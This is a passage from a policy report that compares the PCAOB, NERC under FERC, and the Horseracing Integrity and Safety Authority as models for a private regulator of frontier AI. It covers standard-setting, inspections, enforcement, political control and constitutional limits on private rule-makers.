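Politics still affected appointments to the new board, even though it was independent of accountants. In October 2002 the SEC's commissioners voted three to two to make William Webster, a former director of the FBI and CIA, its first chairman. The majority chose him over John Biggs, who had served on the Public Oversight Board and whom many in the profession opposed. Webster resigned within weeks over his role at a company accused of fraud. The GAO later examined the selection in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) and called for a better process.

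### Temporary standards that lasted for two decades

The PCAOB needed auditing standards before it had time to write its own, so it adopted the profession's on 16 April 2003, as the Act allowed. The SEC approved them nine days later. The AICPA (2004) lists five sets of these "interim" standards, covering auditing, related attestation work, quality control, ethics and independence. Because the AICPA had written them, the PCAOB needed the AICPA's consent even to post them online, according to the PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site*.

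The board had full power to change these standards, and it replaced some fairly soon, including those on assessing risk, which it rewrote in 2010. Others lasted far longer. Auditors often verify a balance by writing directly to a company's bank or customers, a procedure called confirmation. The profession's standard for it dated from the early 1990s. The PCAOB proposed a replacement in 2010 but did not finish it. It adopted a new standard in 2023, which applied to accounts for years ending from June 2025. It replaced the profession's statement of an auditor's general responsibilities only in 2024.

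Of the profession's standards that the PCAOB adopted temporarily, those on quality control have lasted longest, although weak quality control was among the main concerns in 2002. The board adopted a replacement in 2024 and then postponed it by a year, to 15 December 2026, according to Accounting Today's *Fireside chat with PCAOB acting chair George Botic*. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a new chairman outlined plans in June 2026 to revise the replacement before it had taken effect. The profession's quality control standards were still in use at that point, more than 23 years after the PCAOB had adopted them.

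The profession's rules stayed in force by default, whether or not they were good, and replacing them required a majority of the board to agree on a new standard. An AI standards body would probably begin with the developers' own safety frameworks, as Google proposes. A statute could give those first standards an expiry date, so that the body would have to defend them publicly to keep them.

### Whether inspections improved audits

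PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check the work behind them. The main result is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all inspected firms, this share rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

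These figures are a poor measure of audit quality, though they look alarming after twenty years of inspections. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 companies and inspectors examine 50 of the most complicated. If they find ten deficient, the published rate is 20%, though the rate for all 1,000 might be much lower. If they choose 50 harder cases the next year and find 15 deficient, the rate rises to 30%, even though the firm's work may be no worse. The accounts can also be right when the audit is deficient, because the auditor may have reached the right answer with too little evidence.

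The last point is a weaker defence than it sounds, because an auditor without enough evidence cannot know whether the accounts are right, and investors pay for an audit so that they need not rely on luck. The objection about selection is stronger, but inspectors could largely meet it by examining a random sample each year and reporting those results separately. People would still disagree about what to count, and *In the Arena*, a PCAOB speech to academics, discusses the need for a definition of audit quality.

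Researchers have therefore looked for changes in what auditors do after inspections. In 2017, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox published one such study on audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. An auditor who finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an adverse opinion. DeFond and Lennox compared audit firms where inspectors had found many deficiencies in internal control audits with audit firms where they had found fewer, before and after the inspection reports. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

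Auditors issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had found higher rates of deficiency in their audits. The increase included clients whose accounts later proved to have been misstated at the time. This is better evidence that audits improved than greater strictness alone, which could mean that nervous auditors were criticising sound companies. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that auditors were doing more work. The study does not show whether the improvement was worth the cost to companies.

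Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, but some countries refused to let its inspectors in. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux used this as a natural experiment, comparing auditors in those countries with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the next year and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

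Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that do not, and some may have tightened their own rules at about the same time. The two groups were similar beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. In a 2020 study, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett looked at investors instead. Using the fact that the new regime reached companies at different times, they found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the PCAOB, apparently because investors trusted the numbers more.

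Together, the three studies are good evidence that inspections improved audits. They compare audits with and without inspection, or with more and less criticism from inspectors. They do not compare the PCAOB with a better-run version of peer review. Still, auditors seem to have changed how they worked because they might be inspected by someone who was neither a competitor nor a paid reviewer.

### The leak of inspection plans to KPMG

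Inspections are less useful if a firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2014 KPMG received about twice as many adverse comments from inspectors as its competitors did. The next year it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. Before leaving, Sweet copied confidential documents, and at KPMG he told his superiors which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

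Another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, soon joined KPMG. She stayed in touch with Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG. In 2016 Wada gave her a list of that year's planned inspections, and KPMG staff quietly went back over some of the audits on it before the inspectors arrived. He passed on another list in early 2017. This time a KPMG partner who learned of it reported it, and the firm told the authorities.

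KPMG dismissed five partners and another employee over the leak, which the PCAOB had not itself discovered. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over cheating on internal training tests.

The Act's independence rules had focused on board members, who could take no money from accounting firms and could not practise before the board for a year after leaving. For former staff, the ban on practice could last at most a year, and the Act set no minimum. The ban covered only practice before the board, so an inspector could still take a job with a firm he had just inspected. A longer ban that covered such jobs might have deterred Sweet, but it would also have made inspectors harder to recruit, because experience at the large firms is their main qualification and a job there is their best route to a higher salary.

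This problem would be more serious for an AI standards body. The held-out tests that Hassabis wants would lose their value if a former tester described them to a new employer. A few companies employ many of the people able to write such tests, and pay far more than most public bodies. Replacing the tests regularly, as he also proposes, would limit the damage. The body could also reduce the risk by letting no single employee see all the tests and by barring testers from joining a developer whose model they had recently examined.

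### Political control of the board

The accounting profession could no longer withhold the PCAOB's funding, but the SEC could, and it could also replace the PCAOB's leaders. The Public Oversight Board had recommended that the heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury jointly appoint the first members of a new institute, and that only a two-thirds vote of the institute's own board could remove a member. Congress instead let the SEC make the appointments after consulting the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury.

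The Act gives PCAOB members staggered five-year terms, and it originally let the SEC remove them only for serious misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2010. The SEC replaced the whole board in December 2017, after the KPMG leak. In 2021, under a new administration, the SEC dismissed the chairman and invited applications for all five seats.

Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. That May the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have transferred the board's work to the SEC and ended its separate fee. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other and that the PCAOB was expensive. Opponents feared losing its specialised staff and the agreements that let it inspect auditors abroad. The Senate never voted on whether the board should exist. It dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not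 qualify for the special procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority.

In July 2025 the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC then advertised all five seats before they were vacant. The AICPA's chief executive took this as a sign that the remaining members would not stay, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The SEC chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm EY, as chairman and named three other new members, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. George Botic, the acting chair, was the only member who stayed.

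Having a retired auditor in charge of the PCAOB is weak evidence that the audit profession has captured it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows it, and Allen and Ramanna found that FASB members with a background in auditing did not propose measurably different standards. The changes to the PCAOB's budget and work matter more in judging whether it has been captured.

| Year | PCAOB budget |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $384.7 million |
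| 2025 | $399.7 million |
| 2026 | $362.1 million |
| 2027 | $350 million, if the SEC approves |

*PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the 2026 cuts followed pressure from the SEC and reduced the chair's pay, previously more than $670,000 a year, by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. There was a reasonable case for reducing a salary that high. Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that the fee on companies fell by 18.4%, twice the percentage cut to the budget. Atkins called the SEC's oversight a "crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms and compared the fee to a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

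The Act lets the PCAOB pay its staff at private-sector rates and collect a fee that Congress does not have to appropriate. Thomas wants a private body for AI largely because of these two advantages. Both now depend on whether the SEC's chairman wants the PCAOB to be well funded.

The board's methods are also changing. In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that inspections should focus more on firms' systems for managing quality and less on individual audits. He also wanted regular consultation with firms about the standards (Gunderson Dettmer, 2026, *A New Day at the PCAOB*). In July 2026 the PCAOB named 12 people to a council on modernising inspections. In August it said it would close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The five-year plan it approved in November directs enforcement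 towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

One sensible argument for looking at systems is that a firm's leaders decide how much time and training auditors get, so correcting those decisions may prevent more bad audits than criticising them one at a time. The board has also invited public comment on its agenda for the first time. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that investors and lawmakers responded by asking for tougher action on threats such as private equity's growing ownership of accounting firms.

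However, peer review also concentrated on systems, and Andersen's systems passed. DeFond and Lennox's results came from criticism of particular audits. An inspector who finds a good procedure still needs to open enough files to see whether the firm follows it. Enforcement that waits for provable losses will also miss careless audits that happened to do no harm. For frontier AI, waiting for losses would mean punishing a developer for skipping a safety test only after its model had caused damage.

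### Gadinis's proposal for AI

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the example of accounting to argue that AI needs independent standard-setters and auditors rather than a new federal agency. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) begins with the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He says the decision left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, and that an AI regulator would be too.

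He thinks developers have already built much of what is needed. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. Microsoft's internal process for sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that companies follow their own procedures. He points to OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to restrain its chief executive and failed when it tried. He would add a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to verify that each one meets it.

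His model is the international counterpart of the FASB. Accountancy bodies founded it in 1973, and for 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it reformed. In 2001 its standard-setting board became independent of the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who had left their firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

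The PCAOB's recent history supports his fear of political control. Within a year, an SEC chairman forced out its leader and pressed it to cut its budget, without a change in the law. A veto limited to appointments, like the one in Thomas's design, would prevent some of this.

The same history makes the auditing half of the proposal harder. In 2001 American companies already had written standards and outside auditors, and Andersen still approved Enron's accounts. AI auditors chosen and paid by developers would have the same reason to be lenient, so someone would need the power to inspect them, punish them and, if necessary, stop them from auditing. Those powers generally require a statute and, if a private body holds them, a supervising agency under the private nondelegation doctrine. Even the international standard-setter reformed because the SEC could refuse to recognise its work. If no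 public authority could refuse to recognise an AI standard, its writers would have much less reason to give up control.

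## The electric grid: NERC under FERC

The electric grid is the closest model for rules against AI catastrophes, because a utility can neglect a safeguard for a decade without consequence and then have a blackout that cuts off power to millions of people. Large blackouts are rare, so NERC doesn't get the regular evidence of whether its rules work that FINRA gets from brokers cheating some customers every year. Google names the grid first in its list of examples.

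### From voluntary standards to law

American utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. It wrote operating standards but could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Utilities had some reason to comply, because one company's mistake can spread to its neighbours through the lines that connect them. By the late 1990s NERC itself was asking Congress to make the standards enforceable.

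On 14 August 2003 three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Alarm software in its control room had failed, so its operators didn't realise what was happening. Power shifted to other lines, which overloaded and shut off, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost electricity. A joint American and Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

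The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, allowing FERC to certify one private body to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. The statute requires that body to be independent of the grid's users, owners and operators, while giving them fair representation in the selection of its directors. A committee of NERC's members elects its trustees, who come from outside the industry. Electricity customers pay for NERC through their bills.

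### How a standard gets made

NERC's newest standards concern data centres, including those that train and run AI models. Data centres protect their computers from grid disturbances by switching to backup power. If many switch at once, the grid suddenly has more electricity than it needs, and the voltage can spike. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Inside Climate News) describes 60 data centres dropping off the grid together, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres in northern Virginia removed 3,800 megawatts of demand on 22 July 2026, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

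A new standard starts with a written request, which anyone may submit. NERC's Standards Committee authorised the request on data centres on 18 March 2026. A drafting team, made up mainly of industry engineers, then writes the text. NERC publishes it for comment and puts it to an industry ballot, which may take several rounds. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that the data-centre standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October. NERC's board must then adopt a standard before NERC can file it with FERC. POWER's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. If FERC approves, the rules will cover computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more.

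NERC already planned to file by the end of the year, but in July FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered it to do so, seeking "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The order also required a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC (2026) had meanwhile drafted a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind of notice, to cover the gap. Companies that receive an alert must report how they have responded, but they don't have to take the steps it recommends.

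NERC went from request to filing in eight months, which is fast for it. The growth of data centres made the problem urgent, and it probably also helped that much of the burden fell on newcomers. Most voters came from established grid companies, and data centres were not yet registered with NERC. An AI standards body run by the largest developers might likewise move quickly on rules for companies outside it, such as developers of open-weight models, and more slowly on rules for its own members.

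### How a minority can block a standard

Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, small customers and government bodies. At least 75% of the people who joined the ballot pool must respond, and an abstention counts as a response. NERC then works out the share of yes votes within each segment, leaving out abstentions, and averages the segments:

approval = sum of (segment weight × share in favour) ÷ sum of segment weights

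A segment has a weight of 1 if it casts at least ten yes or no votes. Below ten, each vote adds 0.1 to the weight. A standard needs two-thirds approval.

Suppose seven segments cast 50 votes each and are 90% in favour. The other three, including the generators, cast 20 votes each and are 90% against.

| Segments | Votes for | Votes against | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven in favour | 315 | 35 | 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 |
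| Three opposed | 6 | 54 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| All ten | 321 | 89 | 6.6 |

The standard has the support of 78% of the voters, but its weighted approval is 6.6 ÷ 10, or 66%, and it fails.

Without the weighting, several hundred transmission owners could outvote a few dozen generators. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), no single interest category may be able to defeat a proposal either. But categories can vote together, and some companies belong to several. NERC (2026) reminded voters before the data-centre ballot that a company and its affiliates may hold one vote in each segment. A large utility that owns power lines and power stations, supplies homes and trades electricity could therefore vote in four of the ten segments. An AI body that copied this system would have the same problem with Google, which develops models, sells computing power and builds products that use the models.

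Segments that cast few votes lose influence. Suppose two of the seven supportive segments in the example, small customers and government bodies, each cast only five votes, all in favour. Their weights each fall to 0.5 and approval drops to 5.8 ÷ 9, or 64%, even though both segments now support the standard unanimously. Low turnout can also defeat a popular standard. In a hypothetical ballot in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), a proposal with 83% weighted approval fails because only 64% of the pool responded.

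### What FERC can and cannot do

FERC can approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". If it disapproves any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to propose a standard, or a change to one, on "a specific matter" by a set date. It cannot write a standard itself or edit NERC's text. FERC has more power over NERC's procedures, because the statute lets it propose changes to NERC's own rules and put them into effect after public comment.

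When FERC judges a standard's content, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. It may disagree with NERC's engineers about, for example, how long a power station should keep running in extreme cold, but it has to take their reasoning seriously and explain why it disagrees. The statute does not define how much weight is due. The Energy Bar Association's *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* notes that it is also unclear how far FERC may dictate how NERC addresses a "specific matter". A sufficiently detailed order would amount to writing the standard. FERC has usually avoided this problem by letting NERC propose an alternative that works equally well.

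As an exception, the statute bars FERC from deferring to NERC on how a standard affects competition. If a standard would burden small generators more than large ones, for example, FERC has to judge that effect for itself. A similar clause could be useful in an AI statute, since a few rivals would be writing rules for one another.

FERC used these powers heavily in its first review. In Order 693, issued in March 2007, it approved 83 of NERC's 107 proposed standards but ordered improvements to 56 of those. It left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. Because FERC approved the flawed standards instead of rejecting them, utilities had binding rules that summer rather than voluntary ones.

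The improvements could take years. For example, a footnote in NERC's text seemed to let a utility plan to cut off some customers if a single line or generator failed. In Order 693, FERC told NERC to clarify the footnote. NERC still had not done so by March 2010, when FERC set a deadline. The version NERC filed in 2011 let utilities plan such cuts after consulting interested parties, and FERC sent it back in April 2012 as too vague to enforce. NERC then proposed numerical limits, which FERC approved in October 2013. If FERC had been able to edit the text itself, it might have finished several years earlier, but it would have had to choose the limits without NERC's engineers.

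Thomas is right that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response as far as the standard itself is concerned, since FERC can only send another inadequate draft back. But section 215 also lets FERC "take such action as is necessary or appropriate" against NERC to make it comply with an order. In principle, FERC could presumably withdraw NERC's certification, but it would then need another organisation able to do the job. That step is so drastic that NERC has little reason to expect it. Thomas's remedy for AI, a supervisor that can write the rule itself if the private body fails, is a more credible threat.

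### When the industry votes no

By 2010 FERC had noticed that the industry could vote down a change to a standard even after FERC had ordered it and NERC had drafted it. FERC told NERC to fix this flaw, and in 2011 it approved a special procedure, section 321 of NERC's rules.

If a ballot fails to approve a standard that answers a FERC order, the board can send it back, hold a public technical conference and call one more vote within 45 days. Two-thirds approval still passes it. If approval is lower but at least 60%, the board can consider adopting the standard anyway after taking public comments. If the standard is still not adopted, or if the drafters produce nothing suitable, the board can have the Standards Committee or NERC's own staff prepare a text to file with FERC. In the example above, 66% approval would not necessarily stop the rule if FERC had ordered it.

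The board first used the procedure in August 2024, for a standard on the electronic equipment that connects solar farms, wind farms and batteries to the grid. In 2016, a California wildfire caused a disturbance on the grid, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power disconnected. NERC had known since then that such equipment could disconnect at the wrong moment. FERC ordered new standards in October 2023, with the first due in November 2024. Owners of the equipment objected to the draft, and it repeatedly failed in ballots. A revised version passed the extra vote in October 2024, and FERC approved it in July 2025.

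Section 321 is a useful protection against an industry veto, but the board used it only after a ballot had failed and a federal deadline was approaching. It also does not apply to risks on which FERC has issued no order.

### Gunfire in California and ice in Texas

On the night of 16 April 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation in California, then fired rifles at the substation for nearly 20 minutes, disabling 17 large transformers. Operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but the attack worried officials because the loss of a few more substations might have been much harder to make up for. After heavy press coverage in early 2014, FERC ordered NERC on 7 March to file a physical security standard within 90 days, and NERC filed one in 77 days.

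The standard required owners to identify substations whose loss could make the wider grid unstable, have an outside party check the list, and prepare a security plan for each site. FERC approved it that November. The quick process produced a limited standard, which let owners make the first judgement about which sites counted and covered relatively few. In December 2022 gunfire at two North Carolina substations cut off about 45,000 customers. FERC asked NERC that month to examine whether the standard was adequate. More than three years later, a revised version was on the NERC board's June agenda for adoption (NERC, 2026).

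The record on cold-weather standards is much worse. In February 2011 frozen equipment shut down power stations across Texas, and rolling blackouts affected about 3.2 million customers there. FERC and NERC staff reported that August that many of the same power stations had failed in a freeze in 1989, after which state regulators recommended improvements but did not require them. The 2011 report again recommended better protection, and NERC published voluntary guidance. Cold disrupted generation on a large scale in 2014 and 2018, but FERC and NERC staff did not recommend a mandatory standard until after the 2018 event. NERC was still working on that standard when the February 2021 storm arrived.

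| | Physical security | Cold weather |
|---|---|---|
| Warning event | April 2013 | February 2011 |
| First federal response | FERC order with a 90-day deadline, March 2014 | Recommendations, August 2011 |
| NERC files a standard | May 2014 | June 2021 |
| FERC approves it | November 2014 | August 2021 |
| It takes effect | October 2015 | April 2023 |
| Time from event to binding rule | About 2½ years | About 12 years |

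FERC and NERC published their findings on the 2021 storm that November. For more than two days, the Texas grid was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand. The grid operator had to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand to prevent a complete collapse, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The Texas health department later counted 246 deaths from the storm.

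Frozen equipment caused 44% of the generator failures across the affected region, and fuel problems, mainly shortages of natural gas, caused another 31%. In 81% of the freeze-related failures, the temperature was still above the minimum at which the unit was supposed to work. A winter standard would probably have prevented some of the outages, but not those that began with the gas supply, because NERC has authority only over the bulk electricity system and cannot require a gas producer to protect its wells. An AI body with authority only over developers would have a similar gap. It could not, for example, require a cloud company to protect the models it hosts from theft.

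The first cold-weather standard also came too late for the next storm, in December 2022. FERC had approved it, but it was not yet in force when cold knocked out about 90,500 megawatts of generating capacity across the eastern half of the country.

A stricter standard followed in February 2023, but it contained a large exception. A generator's owner could declare that technical, commercial or operational constraints prevented it from protecting a unit, and the standard did not clearly define when such a declaration was justified. FERC approved the standard but ordered NERC to tighten the exception, then found the next version insufficient too. NERC's board used section 321 again in early 2025 to produce a third version, which FERC approved that September, more than 14 years after the Texas freeze of 2011.

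### Penalties

NERC and its regional bodies can fine a company that breaks a standard. The fine takes effect no sooner than 31 days after NERC files it with FERC, which can cancel or change it. FERC can also penalize a company directly. The 2005 Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation, and Congress has tied the limit to inflation.

Large fines are rare. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a blackout that began when an engineer switched off protective equipment at a substation. In 2019 NERC fined an unnamed company, which reporters identified as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations of NERC's cybersecurity standards. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), the system began with rigid, bright-line rules. NERC has since concentrated on serious risks, and companies usually pay nothing for minor violations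 they correct. This is a reasonable use of staff time, since thousands of paperwork cases slowed enforcement in the early years.

However, outsiders cannot easily check whether NERC is lenient about cybersecurity violations. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have withheld all their filings on them from the public because the details could help attackers. That risk is real, and Google gives the same reason for keeping AI audits confidential, but FERC at least sees every NERC case.

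Fines could not have prevented the 2021 Texas blackouts, however large they were, because the advice on winter protection was voluntary and a power station that ignored it had broken no NERC standard.

### Whether industry drafting is fast

Thomas argues that an industry can write rules faster and more expertly than a government agency, and Google calls the approach "nimble". NERC has sometimes done so. It wrote the Metcalf standard in less than half the time FERC then took to approve it, and it prepared the first data-centre standards within a year. But it had a federal deadline in both cases. Without one, NERC spent a decade on a cold-weather rule that would impose costs on the generators whose votes it needed to pass the rule.

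Thomas expects this problem, writing that without outside pressure, a private body's best strategy is to satisfy the statute with one set of rules "and then stop". He also wants to copy one of NERC's better features, a technical committee through which industry experts can warn the board directly about new dangers. AI developers' safety officers would sit on his version. NERC's experience suggests that issuing warnings is easier than turning them into rules. Its own staff helped write the reports on the freezes of 2011 and 2018, but Texas still had no binding rule in 2021.

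In NERC's defense, FERC was just as slow. From 2011 onwards, FERC could have ordered a cold-weather standard but chose to rely on recommendations. Haste can also be risky on a grid, because a badly written setting for protective equipment can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. The people who operate the equipment are likely to notice such a mistake. NERC's standards also apply in much of Canada, where an American agency could not impose its own.

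Its results have also improved. FERC and NERC found better preparation and coordination during the Arctic cold of winter 2026 than in earlier storms. North America has had no cascading blackout as large as that of 2003 since the standards became mandatory. The lack of a comparable blackout is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 38 years between the great northeastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003 passed under voluntary arrangements.

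NERC's leaders have nevertheless accepted that the process is too slow. In February 2025 the board set up a task force to redesign it. Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* traces that decision partly to the previous year's trouble with the solar and cold-weather standards. That July the task force called for "transformational change" in a white paper that also covered balloting (NERC 2025). In February 2026 the board accepted the task force's final recommendations, including a review of priorities twice a year, according to Mitchell's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. NERC took comments on the necessary rule changes until 26 October.

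Some critics doubt that a better procedure will be enough. In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) argue that self-regulation was adequate when regulated monopolies ran almost every part of electricity production, but that NERC is failing to adapt to a grid with far more wind and solar power. The change in ownership also affects protection against cold. A monopoly could usually charge its customers for insulating a power station if a state regulator agreed, whereas a Texas generator that spent the money had to compete with others that had not. A frontier AI developer that spends money on precautions likewise has to compete with any that do not.

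## Horse racing and the constitutional limits on private rule-makers

FERC can reject NERC's standards but cannot rewrite them, while the SEC can reject or rewrite FINRA's rules. The Constitution requires an agency to keep some minimum level of control over a private rule-maker, and since 2021 the courts have debated that minimum mostly in lawsuits over horse racing. Developers unhappy with a private AI regulator would probably bring the same claims.

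### The coal cases

In 1935 Congress passed a law to stabilise the coal industry. If the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agreed with a majority of the miners on maximum working hours, those hours bound every other producer. Minimum wages worked in a similar way within each district. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), partly because it let some firms regulate their rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) quotes the Court calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". A similar law for AI would let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on a testing rule and impose it on Cohere.

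Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of producers could now propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards were subordinate to the commission. These two cases are the basis of the private nondelegation doctrine.

They did not settle how closely the public body must review what it approves. The Court returned to this question in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to decide what telecoms carriers must pay. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court found it enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's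 approval, "regardless of how freely given". The doctrine therefore does little to address Hammond's finding that supervising agencies tend to defer to the private bodies they oversee.

### The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority

State commissions used to regulate American thoroughbred racing, each with its own rules on drugs and track safety. After several scandals, Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020. The Act gave the job to a private nonprofit corporation in Kentucky, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

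HISA writes the rules and sends them to the FTC, which publishes them for comment and has 60 days to decide whether to approve them. HISA also enforces the rules. A separate private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, tests horses for drugs and brings the cases. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains that a trainer is liable for a banned substance in a horse's sample even without evidence that the trainer knew about it. The trainer can accept the charge or go to arbitration. After arbitration, the trainer can ask an administrative law judge to hear the case afresh, then ask the FTC to review it, and finally go to federal court. The suspension or fine normally stays in force throughout.

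Under the original law, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to HISA's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question HISA's views. Racehorse owners and trainers had already sued. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this review was too weak because it let a private body make policy that the agency could not overrule.

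Congress fixed the law about six weeks later by adding a sentence to a large spending bill. The sentence let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules. Congress borrowed the wording from the law that governs the SEC and FINRA.

The owners and trainers said this changed little, since HISA still wrote the first draft and a rule could bind them until the FTC changed it. Duncan's opinion for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) rejects both points, because private drafting had never been the problem and the FTC could postpone a rule's effective date while it considered changes. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits also accepted the amended rulemaking system.

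The constitutional defect in 2022 was that the FTC could refuse a rule only on narrow grounds, and giving the agency power to rewrite rules may not be the only cure. An agency that could refuse a rule for any good policy reason would arguably satisfy *Consumers' Research* even if it could not edit the rule. FERC has roughly this power over NERC's standards. Google's "ultimate veto" could pass on the same basis if the statute let the agency veto rules on policy grounds. The agency still could not get a stricter rule, which is a policy weakness rather than a constitutional defect.

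### The split over enforcement

The amendment did not address HISA's power to investigate and punish. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held this power unconstitutional too, while the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld it. The Supreme Court let HISA keep enforcing its rules in the meantime. On 30 June 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Court told all three circuits to reconsider.

The Sixth Circuit reached the same result that December. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton began his opinion, "Sometimes government works", Courthouse News reported. The court reasoned that a judge, and perhaps the FTC, could review any penalty HISA imposed. The FTC could also use its new power over the rules to supervise HISA more closely, for example by requiring it to get permission before bringing a case.

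On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit also stood by its earlier view, holding that HISA's enforcement powers, from subpoenas and searches to fines and lawsuits, were unconstitutional because HISA could use them "without the FTC's say-so". By the time the FTC could review a penalty, the trainer might have served a suspension or settled to avoid a worse one. HISA had pointed out that FINRA also punishes people, but the court answered that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration or remove its directors, while the FTC has no such powers over HISA.

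Texas, which had joined the lawsuit, offered figures in 2024 that support the Fifth Circuit's description. SCOTUSblog reports that HISA had issued more than 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and taken over 375 enforcement actions on drugs since July 2022. The FTC's website listed only 13 cases in which an administrative law judge had reviewed penalties, or about one in 180. Government review of HISA's decisions was therefore rare, though this doesn't show that HISA treated people unfairly, since many of the unreviewed cases were probably minor or undisputed.

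The Sixth Circuit has the better legal argument, though, because the challengers wanted the courts to strike down the entire enforcement system. They therefore had to show that it could not be run lawfully, and it could be if an FTC rule required permission for each case. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing the permission requirement into an AI statute.

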